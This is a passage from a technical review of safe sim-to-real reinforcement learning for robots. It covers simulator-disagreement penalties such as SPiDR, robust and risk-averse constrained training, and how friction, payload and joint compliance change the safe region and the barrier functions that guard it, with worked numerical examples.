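All the simulators here are identical, so changing how often training draws each one makes no difference. More accurate simulators would reduce the violation but not eliminate it. The construction works for any nonzero error up to 25 percentage points because the policy uses its whole budget in simulation, leaving no margin for the error.

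### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues proved a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D.

D measures how far the simulated next states are from the real ones, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation, with later steps weighted less. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. L is an upper limit on how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states. It is large if, for example, one step towards a staircase greatly raises the chance of a fall.

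In the three-state example, the states lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with the fast state at 1 and the slow state at 2. Matching reality means moving 10% of the outcomes by 1, which gives a distance of 0.1. The error affects only the first step, which has a weight of 0.1, so D is 0.01. The future cost is 10 in the fast state and 0 in the slow one, so L is 10. The extra term is therefore 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.9, exactly the gap between 5.4 and 6.3.

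D depends on where the policy goes, so a policy can reduce it by avoiding situations that the simulators model badly. Training can encourage this by adding γL times the distance to the cost of each step. In the example, the bold action then has a training cost of 6.3 and the careful one 5.4, so only the careful action stays within the budget. A proof by As and colleagues shows that if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term, any policy whose penalized cost is within the budget in simulation also keeps its original cost within the budget on the real robot.

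However, engineers can't calculate this penalty without knowing the real dynamics, and the guarantee covers only the expected discounted cost, not each run.

### Disagreement between simulators as a penalty

The SPiDR method replaces the unknown distance with something engineers can measure, the disagreement among randomized simulators. It changes each step of training as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action, and one simulator moves the robot on as usual.
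2. Several other simulators, each with its own randomly drawn parameters, predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. The software calculates the variance of these predictions for each state variable and adds the variances together. The sum is v(s, a).
4. The training cost becomes c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where the coefficient λ sets the degree of pessimism.

Any standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can then train the policy.

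For the robot with one coordinate, x′ = x + bu, the penalty acts as a safety margin that grows with the command. If b is 0.5 in half of the simulators and 1.5 in the other half, their predictions differ by u, and their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.25u². The disagreement is 0.16 for a command of 0.8, 0.04 for a command of 0.4, and zero for no command. In a simulated pole-balancing task, disagreement also generally grew with the size of the command. For any command other than zero, it was highest near the upright position, where small errors matter most.

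On three simulated legged robots, policies stayed within their budgets whenever the method compared at least eight simulators. Training with up to 32 simulators took only marginally longer than ordinary domain randomization.

A simpler alternative is to train with a lower budget, which applies the same margin everywhere. When As and colleagues tried this on a real car, the cost fell but stayed above the limit, even with a training budget of zero. The training algorithm had failed to find a policy that met the zero budget.

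### Tests on a race car and a four-legged robot

On two robots, As and colleagues compared SPiDR with ordinary domain randomization. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving its arena, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The four-legged Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs might strike each other. Each policy trained only in simulation and then had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

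Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality on both robots. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots. On the car, it also earned more reward, because its slower driving avoided the overshoots common with ordinary randomization. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and reality. The safety result on the Go1 also held with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

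These results are a weaker test of a controller's first run on a real robot than they seem, because λ was tuned over repeated runs on that robot. As and colleagues first choose values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start with the largest value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost comes close to the budget. They report that the first deployment was already safe when λ started high enough, and that later trials only improved performance, but an engineer has to judge what is high enough before that first deployment.

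Widening the randomization range did not remove the need for the penalty. In a simulated version of the car task, controllers trained with ordinary randomization still broke the limit when the range of the throttle parameter grew from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included, and no throttle setting can reproduce a skid. Automatic domain randomization adjusts the ranges as training proceeds, but Gao and colleagues note that it adapts only the parameters engineers have chosen to vary.

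### Errors that all the simulators share

Disagreement measures how much the simulators differ from one another, which may not match how much they differ from reality. In the three-state example, the outcome of each action is random, so even identical simulators make different predictions. With many simulators, the variance of these predictions is about 0.24 for the bold action and 0.25 for the careful one. Neither figure would change if the simulators were exactly right and the bold action were safe.

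Setting λ to 3.6 can still give the right answer, because the careful action then has a penalized cost of 4.5 + 0.25 × 3.6 = 5.4 and is the only choice that meets the budget. A smaller λ lets the policy sometimes take the bold action, which breaks the real limit, and with a larger λ no policy meets the budget. Choosing 3.6 therefore requires knowing the real error.

When the simulators contain no randomness, their disagreement can be zero even if they all omit the same effect. Suppose the real robot drifts down a slope, so that x′ = x + bu + 0.1, and every simulator omits the drift. If the robot receives no command, all the simulators predict that it will stay still. Because they agree, no value of λ produces a penalty, and the robot moves 0.1 closer to its limit at every step.

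As and colleagues give conditions under which disagreement does bound the true distance. With high probability,

distance ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows.

ε limits how far the real dynamics, and each simulator, may depart from the randomized simulators taken together. Adding simulators doesn't reduce this term. Under the measure used in the proof, the departure is infinite if the real robot can reach a state that is impossible in the simulators. The proof also requires the predictions to have some minimum spread everywhere, and halving that minimum doubles C₁.

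The drifting robot fails both conditions. As and colleagues consider the minimum spread a mild requirement because many real systems are noisy. But noise in the simulators would add the same spread whether or not the simulators included the slope.

Learned models have a similar weakness. *Position* (2025) found that an ensemble of neural networks can underestimate its uncertainty when its members share a systematic bias. In tests of learned models of dynamics, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 in situations that a task policy normally produces, but only 0.027 under random actions. These networks can fail for reasons that don't apply to physics simulators, so the results are only indirect evidence about SPiDR. Danesh and colleagues' check on the ANYmal robot also relied on disagreement, but it used recordings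 from the real robot, where effects missing from the simulator may appear.

The car experiment is the best evidence that dynamics missing from the training simulator need not cause an accident. The simulator omitted tyre forces, yet SPiDR met the safety limit both in a more realistic simulator and on the real car. A likely reason is that uncertainty about the throttle matters most when the car drives hard, which is also when its tyres are most likely to slip, so penalizing that uncertainty also discourages driving that causes slipping.

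Other simulated tests support the same conclusion. In one, the training simulators varied only the strength of a cart's motor, while the test changed the length of the pole the cart had to balance. SPiDR met its budget in all six such tasks, including the simulated car. Averaged over a run, the penalty exceeded the actual difference between training and test costs, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

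Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, independently tested SPiDR in a simulated navigation task. Training varied only motor strength, but the test robot also had a different mass and damping, and its commands took effect one step late. The average cost stayed within the limit, although Tangri and Calliess had chosen λ using trials on the test robots.

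Disagreement can therefore protect against a missing effect when both are large in the same situations, but it protects much less when the missing effect acts alone, as on a robot parked on an icy slope.

### Training for the worst model

Robust constrained reinforcement learning replaces the average over simulators with the worst case over a set P of possible dynamics:

maximize min_p∈P J_p(π) subject to max_p∈P C_p(π) ≤ d.

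P is commonly the set of all models within a given radius of a nominal one, as in *Fuz-RL* (2026). In the three-state example, the nominal model is the simulator, and the radius can be the largest error in the chance of reaching the fast state. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case costs are 6.3 for the bold action and 5.4 for the careful one, so training selects the careful action. With a radius of 0.05, the policy can take the bold action half the time, and its real cost is 5.85. With a radius of 0.15, no policy meets the budget. The guarantee therefore depends on the radius, just as a robust barrier depends on its bound δ.

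Training for the worst case is also difficult. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) points out that the worst model depends on the policy, so it can change as training updates the policy. The model that gives the least reward may also differ from the one that gives the highest cost. To simplify the mathematics, researchers often let the worst case vary independently between states and actions. A leg may then be heavy in one posture and light in the next, which makes the policy cautious about robots that can't exist.

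Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search for a worst model. Their method, RAMU, collects data from a single training environment and alters the recorded movements. If the robot moved from s to s′, RAMU creates alternative outcomes

s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

with x drawn separately for each state variable. In their experiments, x ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, so each part of a movement could be up to 20% larger or smaller.

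RAMU then estimates the future cost of five such outcomes, sorts them from worst to best, and gives the worse ones more weight. With the paper's setting, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five costs are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the plain average is 6 and the weighted average is about 7.9. RAMU weights rewards the same way, giving the lowest reward the most weight.

Queeney and Benosman proved that this weighting is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution in a certain set. Every distribution in the set reweights the outcomes that the perturbations can produce, so the method can't prepare for an outcome that the perturbations never produce. For example, if the training robot never slides sideways, changing its sideways movement by 20% still leaves it at zero.

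RAMU was tested on five simulated tasks, with a budget of 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. The test robots differed from the training robot in pole length, torso length or torso density. The table gives rewards and costs (the number of unsafe steps) relative to ordinary constrained training in a single environment.

| Method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
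| Domain randomization, relevant parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomization helped when it varied the parameter that changed in the test, but hardly at all when it varied another, such as friction. RAMU worked without knowing which parameter would change. Most of its benefit came from simply perturbing the movements, since the plain average already kept 74% of policies within the safety budget. Training with an adversary that sometimes replaced the policy's action with a harmful one did slightly better on safety. But even with the best methods, almost a fifth of the policies exceeded the budget.

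RAMU did much worse on a real robot. When As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings on the Go1, it followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. RAMU had trained in one nominal simulator without domain randomization, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of its weighting. They suggest that the two could work better together, but they didn't test the combination.

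### The price of pessimism

A penalty on uncertainty can steer a robot away from actions that are safe in reality but for which the simulators' predictions differ. The effect on performance varied widely between tests. Caution improved the driving on the race car, and any loss on the Go1 was hard to notice. In Tangri and Calliess's three simulated tasks, SPiDR stayed within the limits but earned less reward than their own method.

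Choosing λ is part of the difficulty. For a simulated running robot, Tangri and Calliess started with 7, which made the average penalty about as large as the highest possible cost, and ended with 0.1. On a simulated frozen lake, the same rule gave 120, but no policy could meet the penalized budget at that value, so they settled on 5. They compared several values in trials on the test systems, which an engineer can't do safely with a new robot.

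The penalty also doesn't shrink as the robot gathers evidence, because SPiDR always compares simulators from the full randomization range. A policy with memory may already have inferred from the robot's first movements that b is 0.5, but training still penalizes it for the possibility that b is 1.5. The SPiDR paper concentrates on policies without memory, for which this makes no difference.

Tangri and Calliess argue that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and doesn't certify a particular policy on a particular robot. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new policy before it controls the robot by reweighting recordings of an older policy known to be safe. If the new policy would have been twice as likely as the older one to choose the recorded actions, the resulting costs count double. Dejavu uses these weighted costs to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost,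 and deploys the policy only if that limit is within the budget.

An inaccurate simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, although a new policy may then need more recordings to pass, or may never pass. Tangri and Calliess capped the total risk of ever deploying an unsafe policy at 10%, however many policies they tested. In their simulated experiments, Dejavu stayed within this limit and achieved higher reward than SPiDR. However, Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps of data from the test system, while SPiDR used none in training.

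The proof also assumes that the weights never exceed a chosen cap, because cutting them off at the cap makes the new policy look safer than it is. For the simulated running robot, the cap removed about 20% of the total weight on average, so the assumption didn't hold. Dejavu also requires the real dynamics to stay fixed.

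## How do friction, payload and compliance change the shape of the safe region?

The safe region depends on how hard the robot can brake and push, and how well it can balance. Friction, payload and compliance (the give in joints and surfaces) all affect those abilities. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used explicit constraints to train controllers for seven different legged robots, and note that software can set limits such as joint angles directly from a robot's description file. Those joint limits don't change when the robot picks up a box, but the robot may have to start slowing a joint earlier to stay within them.

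### Friction and load in a braking robot

Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at speed v. Its brakes can apply a force of at most F, and its tyres slip if the force exceeds μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m is the robot's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The strongest possible deceleration is

a = min(μg, F/m),

and the stopping distance is v²/(2a). The table gives the results for a speed of 2 m/s and a braking force of 200 N.

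| Mass | Friction coefficient | Deceleration the floor allows | Deceleration the brakes allow | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 0.6 (dry) | 5.9 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 0.34 m |
| 50 kg | 0.6 (dry) | 5.9 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 0.50 m |
| 20 kg | 0.1 (slippery) | 1.0 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 2.04 m |
| 50 kg | 0.1 (slippery) | 1.0 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 2.04 m |

On the dry floor, friction limits how hard the robot can brake up to 34 kg, above which the brakes themselves become the limit. Below 34 kg, extra load doesn't increase the stopping distance, because a heavier robot also presses its tyres harder against the floor. Above 34 kg, each extra kilogram adds 1 cm. An engineer who tested the robot at 20 kg and 30 kg would measure no effect and might wrongly conclude that load doesn't matter.

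The effects of load and friction aren't additive either. The load alone adds 0.16 m to the stopping distance and the slippery floor alone adds 1.70 m, but together they add only 1.70 m. Stronger brakes would shorten the heavy robot's stop on the dry floor but not on the slippery one.

Suppose the designer models the 20 kg robot on a dry floor and adds a fixed margin of 0.5 m. On the dry floor, the robot stops half a metre from the wall. On the slippery floor, it begins to brake 0.84 m from the wall and hits it at 1.5 m/s. A margin of 1.70 m would prevent the collision, but it would also keep the robot at least 1.70 m from every wall, even at low speed. At 0.5 m/s, the slippery floor lengthens the stop by only 0.11 m, so the margin is 16 times larger than necessary at that speed.

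A margin that grows with the square of the speed fits this boundary better, and the designer can get one by assuming the slippery floor everywhere. The robot can then reach the wall, but it must slow to 0.82 m/s by the time it is 0.34 m away, where a dry floor would allow 2 m/s. A policy trained with domain randomization must also use one approach speed for both floors if it can neither sense nor infer the friction.

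### Feet, fingers and the friction cone

A foot or fingertip, like a tyre, slips when the force needed along the surface exceeds μ times the force pressing into it. The forces it can apply without slipping therefore form a cone around the perpendicular to the surface. The cone's sides lean 31 degrees from the perpendicular when μ is 0.6, but only 6 degrees when μ is 0.1.

A narrower friction cone can eliminate a gripper's safe region. Two fingers that hold a 1 kg object by friction must each press with at least mg/(2μ), which is 8 N when μ is 0.6. If the object breaks at 30 N, any force between 8 and 30 N is safe. If the object is wet and μ falls to 0.1, each finger needs 49 N, so no force can hold the object without breaking it. A safety margin can't help, because it only removes forces from the allowed range.

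The friction cone sets the steepest slope on which a legged robot can stand without other support. Abdalla, Focchi and colleagues (2020) give this slope as arctan(μ) in *An Efficient Paradigm for Feasibility Guarantees in Legged Locomotion*, and add that a rope can help a robot climb steep terrain. A payload doesn't change the angle at which the feet slip, because it increases the pull down the slope and the grip in the same proportion.

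*Application of Wrench based Feasibility Analysis to the Online Trajectory Optimization* (2017) points out that a friction cone allows a foot to press on the ground with unlimited force, although the leg's motors can produce only a limited force. *The Actuation-consistent Wrench Polytope (AWP) and the Feasible Wrench Polytope (FWP)* (2017) therefore keeps only the forces that lie inside the cone and that the motors can produce. These forces depend on the robot's posture, so a leg may be able to support a load when nearly straight but not when bent.

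*Feasible Region* (Orsolino, Focchi et al., 2019) converts these force limits into a polygon on the ground. The robot can stand still without slipping, tipping or overloading a motor as long as its centre of mass is above this polygon. The algorithm picks a direction and finds the farthest position of the centre of mass at which foot forces within the limits can still support the robot. Repeating this in other directions traces the polygon, usually in less than 10 milliseconds.

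A heavier load makes the polygon smaller. Orsolino and colleagues simulated HyQ, a four-legged hydraulic robot, and gradually increased a downward force on it to 600 N, about the weight of 61 kg. The distance from the centre of mass to the nearest edge of the polygon fell from 0.24 m to about 0.06 m. The robot then moved sideways, and the calculated distance reached zero at about the same time as a joint reached its torque limit. This agreement supports the calculation, at least for a robot standing or moving slowly.

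The polygon also shows why checking each limit separately can be unsafe. For some body positions, one set of foot forces prevents slipping and another stays within the torque limits, but no single set does both. A margin on one limit also doesn't protect against another. If the designer assumes that the motors are 20% weaker than they are, the edges set by friction may not move. Orsolino and colleagues instead recommend shrinking the polygon itself. Shrinking it to 80% of its width leaves room at every edge and removes 36% of the area, but the calculation still relies on the assumed load and friction.

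Outside forces can move the region as well as shrink it. When a robot on flat ground pulls a cart, the cart pulls back with a force F. If F acts at the height z of the robot's centre of mass, the region moves in the opposite direction by Fz/(mg), provided that the feet don't slip and the motors are strong enough. For a 50 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.5 m above the ground, a backward pull of 100 N moves the region forward by 10 cm. Positions near the rear edge become unsafe, while some positions beyond the old front edge become safe. A uniform margin has to be 10 cm to cover the change at the rear, which leaves 20 cm of safe room unused at the front.

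Abdalla and colleagues calculated such shifts for HyQ. They also found that a torque about the vertical axis cut off the corners of the region, where the feet would slip.

### Where the load sits

The effect of a payload depends on its position as well as its weight. Suppose a 15 kg robot carries a 9 kg load 10 cm to one side of its centre. The combined centre of mass moves sideways by 9 × 10/24, or 3.75 cm. This hardly matters on a wide floor, but on a beam 15 cm wide it uses up half the distance from the middle to the edge.

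*Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) reports payload tests with the Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot crossed a 15 cm beam with 11 kg spread evenly, and also with 9 kg on its left side. The heaviest one-sided load it carried across a 10 cm beam was 6 kg. A single payload limit would therefore be too high for some combinations of beam and load position, or too low for others.

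An off-centre load can disturb a robot even when the load is well within its motors' limits. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot carrying 2.5 kg on one side gradually veered left unless its controller adapted to the load. When the load was centred, the adaptive controller increased the torque it commanded in the lower legs roughly in proportion to the weight.

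### Loads that improve balance

A heavier payload can enlarge the safe region, up to a point. In *Balancing of Humanoid with Object Mass*, Song, Peng and Kim (2026) calculated the highest speed a push could give a 3.5 kg humanoid without making it step or fall while it held an object in front of it. With its feet side by side, the robot could withstand stronger pushes as the object's mass increased to 1.2 kg, but its resistance declined beyond that. With one foot half a foot-length ahead of the other, it could withstand the strongest pushes when the object weighed 0.6 kg.

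Carrying extra weight helps the robot balance at first because it presses the feet more firmly against the ground, so the ankles can apply more torque before a foot tips. The robot can also steady itself by pushing against the object it carries, as a tightrope walker does with a pole. But the motors must support the object too, and as its weight increases, their strength eventually becomes the limit.

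Song and colleagues also studied a simplified robot with two moving links of total mass M on a foot of length L. If it carries an object of mass m, the largest ankle torque it can use is

min(½L(M + m)g, τ_max),

where τ_max is the motor's limit. The two terms are equal when m = 2τ_max/(Lg) − M. With a foot 0.254 m long, links of 1.97 kg and a torque limit of 3.56 N·m, this gives 0.89 kg, and their numerical optimization found a switch at 0.9 kg. As with the braking robot, adding weight moves the binding limit from contact with the ground to the motors.

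Relaxing the wrong limit also helps little in the simplified robot. Doubling the foot's length from half its earlier value raised the fastest survivable push from 0.45 to 0.81 m/s but left the heaviest manageable object at 2.8 kg. Doubling the torque limit instead raised that mass to 5.5 kg but barely changed the fastest survivable push.

Song and colleagues then had the humanoid rise from a squat while holding a 0.6 kg object. In one version, they planned the motion with a common safety margin, which kept the centre of pressure under each foot within the middle 91% of the foot's length. The planned motion never reached this limit, yet the robot fell in simulation and on hardware. When it reached the standing position, its position and speed made it impossible to come to rest over its feet. A motion planned to end inside the calculated safe region succeeded.

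This demonstration used one small robot, so it doesn't rule out other margins. A limit on the body's speed might have prevented the fall, but a slightly larger margin of the same kind would have changed nothing, because the original never affected the motion.

Releasing an object immediately changes the safe region and shifts the combined centre of mass. Song and colleagues' planner can account for this because the release is part of the plan. The planner requires the robot alone to be inside the unloaded safe region at the moment of release. Just before then, the robot and object together may be outside the loaded region, since the robot doesn't need to stop while holding the object. A margin calculated for the loaded robot would needlessly forbid this motion.

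### Contact with soft and hard surfaces

When a robot arm touches something, the safe approach speed depends on the stiffness of the surface. Suppose the surface behaves like a spring of stiffness k, and an arm with an effective mass m meets it at speed v. If the motors stop pushing at contact and nothing absorbs energy, all of the arm's kinetic energy goes into the spring:

½mv² = ½kx².

Here x is how far the surface gives way. The peak force is therefore kx = v√(km). If m is 5 kg and the force must stay below 50 N, the maximum speed is very different for the two surfaces below.

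| Surface stiffness | Highest safe speed | Depth at peak force | Time to peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N/m | 0.71 m/s | 5 cm | 111 ms |
| 100,000 N/m | 0.07 m/s | 0.5 mm | 11 ms |

At 0.71 m/s, the safe speed for the soft surface, an arm that hits the hard surface instead applies 500 N, ten times the limit. A controller that sends commands 125 times a second can issue only one or two before the force peaks, so the arm has to be slow enough before contact. Doubling the arm's effective mass has a smaller effect, reducing the safe speed on the soft surface from 0.71 to 0.50 m/s.

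Compliance in the robot itself can make contact safer. If all 5 kg sit behind a spring of 2,000 N/m, the combined stiffness of the robot and the hard surface is about 1,960 N/m, and the safe speed rises from 0.07 to 0.50 m/s. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe Learning-Based Control of Elastic Joint Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that designers of rehabilitation robots use elastic joints to avoid peaks in force. But elasticity also makes it harder to guarantee that the arm stays within its position limits.

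### Why a flexible joint needs a different barrier

A wet floor or a heavier load changes values in the braking robot's equations. A flexible joint adds new variables, because the motor angle θ can differ from the link angle q. With a spring of stiffness K between the motor and the link, and without gravity or friction, the equations for a single joint are

M q̈ = K(θ − q)

J θ̈ = u − K(θ − q),

where M and J are the inertias of the link and the motor, u is the motor torque, and two dots mean acceleration.

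The torque u doesn't appear in the first equation. The link's acceleration depends only on the spring's current twist, so the motor has to turn and change that twist before it can affect the link. For example, if M is 1 kg·m², K is 100 N·m per radian and the spring has a forward twist of 0.1 radians, the link accelerates forward at 10 rad/s² even if the motor has just switched to full reverse.

The relative degree of a quantity is the number of times an engineer must differentiate it before the command appears. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) shows that this number depends on the model even for a task as simple as stopping before a wall, where it is one if the controller commands speed and two if it commands acceleration. The relative degree is two for the angle of a rigid joint under torque control and four for the link angle of a flexible joint.

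A barrier function for the rigid joint assumes that a new torque immediately changes the link's acceleration. On the flexible joint it doesn't, so the filter can satisfy its inequality while the link continues towards the limit. At the same angle and speed, a link may be able to stop in time if its spring is relaxed but not if the spring is pushing it forward. The safe region therefore has to be defined by the motor's angle and speed as well as the link's. A margin on the link angle could still work if the designer knew how far the spring might twist, but a rigid model doesn't provide that bound.

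Lederer and colleagues start with an approximate flexible-joint model and learn its errors from recorded data. Their barrier condition has the correct relative degree and includes a margin for errors that remain after learning. If the learned model is too uncertain, the controller switches to a more cautious one based on known bounds for the inertia and stiffness, so that it can always find a permitted command. They tested this on a simulated arm with two flexible joints. The method learns corrections to a model that already includes the spring, so the engineer must know the joint is flexible. It also assumes noise-free measurements of the link angle and its first three derivatives, which they admit may be hard to obtain.

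### When a rigid model is good enough

If the hidden motion settles quickly, a barrier for the simpler model can still protect the real robot. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, divide a robot's motion into a slow part x and a fast part z:

ẋ = f(x, z, u) and εż = g(z, x, u).

A smaller ε makes the fast part faster. For a flexible joint, x could describe the overall motion of the arm and z the twist of the spring. The simpler model assumes that z settles instantly.

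The barrier carries over under three main conditions. For any fixed slow state and command, the fast part must settle exponentially. The controller must also satisfy the simpler model's barrier condition with a positive margin η:

∇h·f_simple ≥ −α(h) + η.

Finally, ε must be small enough. Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that the real robot then has a safe region of its own, which limits how far z may be from its settled value. This region grows as ε shrinks, and in the limit the only restriction is the original barrier. The margin η therefore covers the short time here in which the fast part is still settling.

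*Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves a related result for robots with uncertain parameters. If the margin is large enough and the hidden motion is fast enough, the slow state may leave its safe region by at most a distance of order ε, so making the hidden motion twice as fast roughly halves this bound.

Stiffness alone doesn't make a flexible joint meet these conditions, because a stiff spring without damping vibrates quickly but never settles. The joint that vibrated 10 times a second with a damping ratio of 0.05 needs about 0.32 seconds for the vibration to shrink to 37% of its original size. The braking robot stops from 2 m/s on a dry floor in about the same time, so a rigid model would predict a movement that fast poorly. At 100 vibrations a second, with the same damping ratio, the vibration shrinks as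 much in about 0.03 seconds, and the rigid model is much more reasonable.

If a payload slows the vibration from 10 to 5 cycles per second, the settling time doubles. A barrier that is valid for the empty arm may fail for the loaded one, even if the engineer enters the correct new mass in the rigid model.

### What a fixed margin can and cannot cover

Let the barrier function h depend on the robot's parameters p as well as on its state x. For the braking robot at a distance d from the wall,

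h = d − v²/(2 min(μg, F/m)).

Suppose no expected change in the parameters lowers h by more than Δ at any state the robot might reach. If the robot keeps h(x, p₀) ≥ Δ for the nominal parameters p₀, it is inside the safe region for every expected set of parameters. If the floor becomes slippery, the robot may use up the margin while it brakes, but it still stops before the wall.

A fixed margin can therefore cover any bounded shift of the boundary, whether it comes from a wet floor, worn brakes or a heavy load. But the margin must be large enough for the worst state and parameters, so it is larger than necessary in milder conditions. With friction coefficients down to 0.1, the 20 kg robot needs a Δ of 1.70 m for speeds up to 2 m/s and 6.8 m for speeds up to 4 m/s. The robust barrier condition can reduce this excess by making the margin depend on the state or the command, although the designer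 still chooses the bounds in advance.

Δ is only a size, so it doesn't indicate which way the boundary will move. The robot that pulls a cart should lean forward, but a uniform margin keeps it away from the front edge as well as the rear. A fixed margin also doesn't indicate when the boundary will move, so the robot keeps the same distance from the wall whether the floor is dry or a wet patch lies just ahead. The claim that margins don't account for changes in the shape of the safe region in advance is therefore correct for uniform, fixed margins.

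### Safe regions calculated for many parameters

Engineers can avoid some of this waste by calculating a different safe region for each value of a parameter. A common way to calculate a region is reachability analysis, which finds the states from which the worst possible disturbance could force a collision whatever the controller does. Traditional methods divide the states into a grid, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so these methods rarely handle more than six.

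*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats the parameter as an extra state that never changes. A neural network is trained in advance to estimate how close the worst disturbance could bring the robot to a collision, from any state and for any parameter value. During operation, the robot enters the current parameter value into the network and immediately gets the corresponding safe region. For a problem with three state variables and one parameter, training took 75 minutes, only slightly longer than for a single fixed value. The largest example had nine state variables and three parameters.

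They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a pursuer. An engine failure cut the vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second and was later repaired. The vehicle narrowly escaped when it used the updated region, but with the original region it started to evade too late and crashed.

However, the vehicle that escaped was already inside the new unsafe region when the engine failed. It survived because it began to evade immediately and the repair came in time. But if the braking robot is 0.34 m from the wall at 2 m/s when the floor becomes slippery, h drops at once from 0 to −1.70 m, and no command can prevent the collision. To avoid it, the robot must slow down before the floor changes, which requires either a worst-case margin or a forecast of the friction.

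Borquez and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the parameter's current value. They give no formal guarantee for the neural network's regions, and they leave to future work any changes that no parameter describes. An unmodelled flexible joint would be such a change.

### Constraints rebuilt from estimated disturbances

A robot that can't identify the parameter can still estimate its effect on the motion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, combine all the unexplained torques on an arm into one disturbance d and use an observer, as on the PUMA arm, to produce an estimate d̂. For a joint with an upper limit q_max, the barrier function is h = q_max − q, and the controller must satisfy

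ḧ + (λ₁ + λ₂)ḣ + λ₁λ₂h ≥ λ₁λ₂ε.

The software calculates ḧ from the motor torque plus the estimate d̂, so the permitted torques change with d̂. The margin ε at the joint limit covers errors in d̂. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set λ₁ to 20 and λ₂ to 40, so a margin of 0.1 radians covers an error of up to 20 × 40 × 0.1 = 80 rad/s² in the joint's predicted acceleration.

The simulations used an excavator arm with four joints and a KUKA arm with seven. The standard barrier ignored the disturbance, and the robust barrier always assumed the largest possible disturbance. The table gives averages over the joints.

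| Barrier | Excavator: time outside limits | Excavator: tracking error | KUKA: time outside limits | KUKA: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.5% | 0.228 | 25.9% | 0.175 |
| Robust | 0% | 0.374 | 0% | 0.247 |
| Rebuilt from estimates | 0% | 0.140 | 0% | 0.115 |

The rebuilt barrier was as safe as the robust one and followed the intended motion much more closely. The disturbances in these tests varied smoothly, which makes them easier for an observer to estimate. In another excavator test, the disturbance had the same maximum size but changed in steps. With a period of 24 seconds, the average tracking error was 0.160. With a period of 8 seconds, the error rose to 0.380, about the same as for the robust barrier in the main test, and the margin reported for the fourth joint grew from 0.42 to 1.00 radians. These margins were calculated from the true disturbance, which is known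 only in simulation.

Like the PUMA method, this one assumes a known limit on how fast the disturbance can change, so its proof doesn't cover a load the arm suddenly picks up. The proof also assumes that the arm stays safe while the observer first settles, and such a load would make the observer settle again.

An observer may also have nothing to detect until the robot needs its full braking force. While the robot rolls at a steady speed with little resistance, it needs almost no force whether it weighs 20 kg or 50 kg, and whether the floor is dry or slippery, so the estimated disturbance is close to zero in every case. The difference appears only when the robot brakes, and by then it may be too close to the wall to stop.

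## Can either defence represent why the dynamics changed?

A disturbance observer, like those on the PUMA and excavator arms, measures how far a robot's motion departs from what its model predicts. It doesn't identify the cause, although the cause can determine what the robot can safely do next. Fixed safety margins don't represent the cause either, and neither do policies trained with domain randomization if they have no memory. Policies with memory can infer a good deal about hidden conditions from half a second of movement.

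### One cause, several parameters

Suppose the motors of a walking robot lose 10% of their torque. If they have overheated, they will recover when the robot rests. If the battery is running down, the loss will grow until someone charges it. If the gears have worn, the loss will last until someone repairs them. A randomized parameter for motor strength has the value 0.9 in all three cases, although the robot's torque will change differently in each over the next hour.

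A single cause tends to change several parameters together. Rain makes a floor slippery and can soak the robot's load. Picking up a box changes the total mass, the centre of mass and the inertia at once. Yet Muratore and colleagues report that the vast majority of randomization methods draw each parameter independently, which keeps the methods simple but severely limits what the distribution can express. Newer inference methods can recover correlations between parameters from real recordings. As of 2021, Muratore and colleagues knew of no work that changed the parameters in response to an event during a simulated run.

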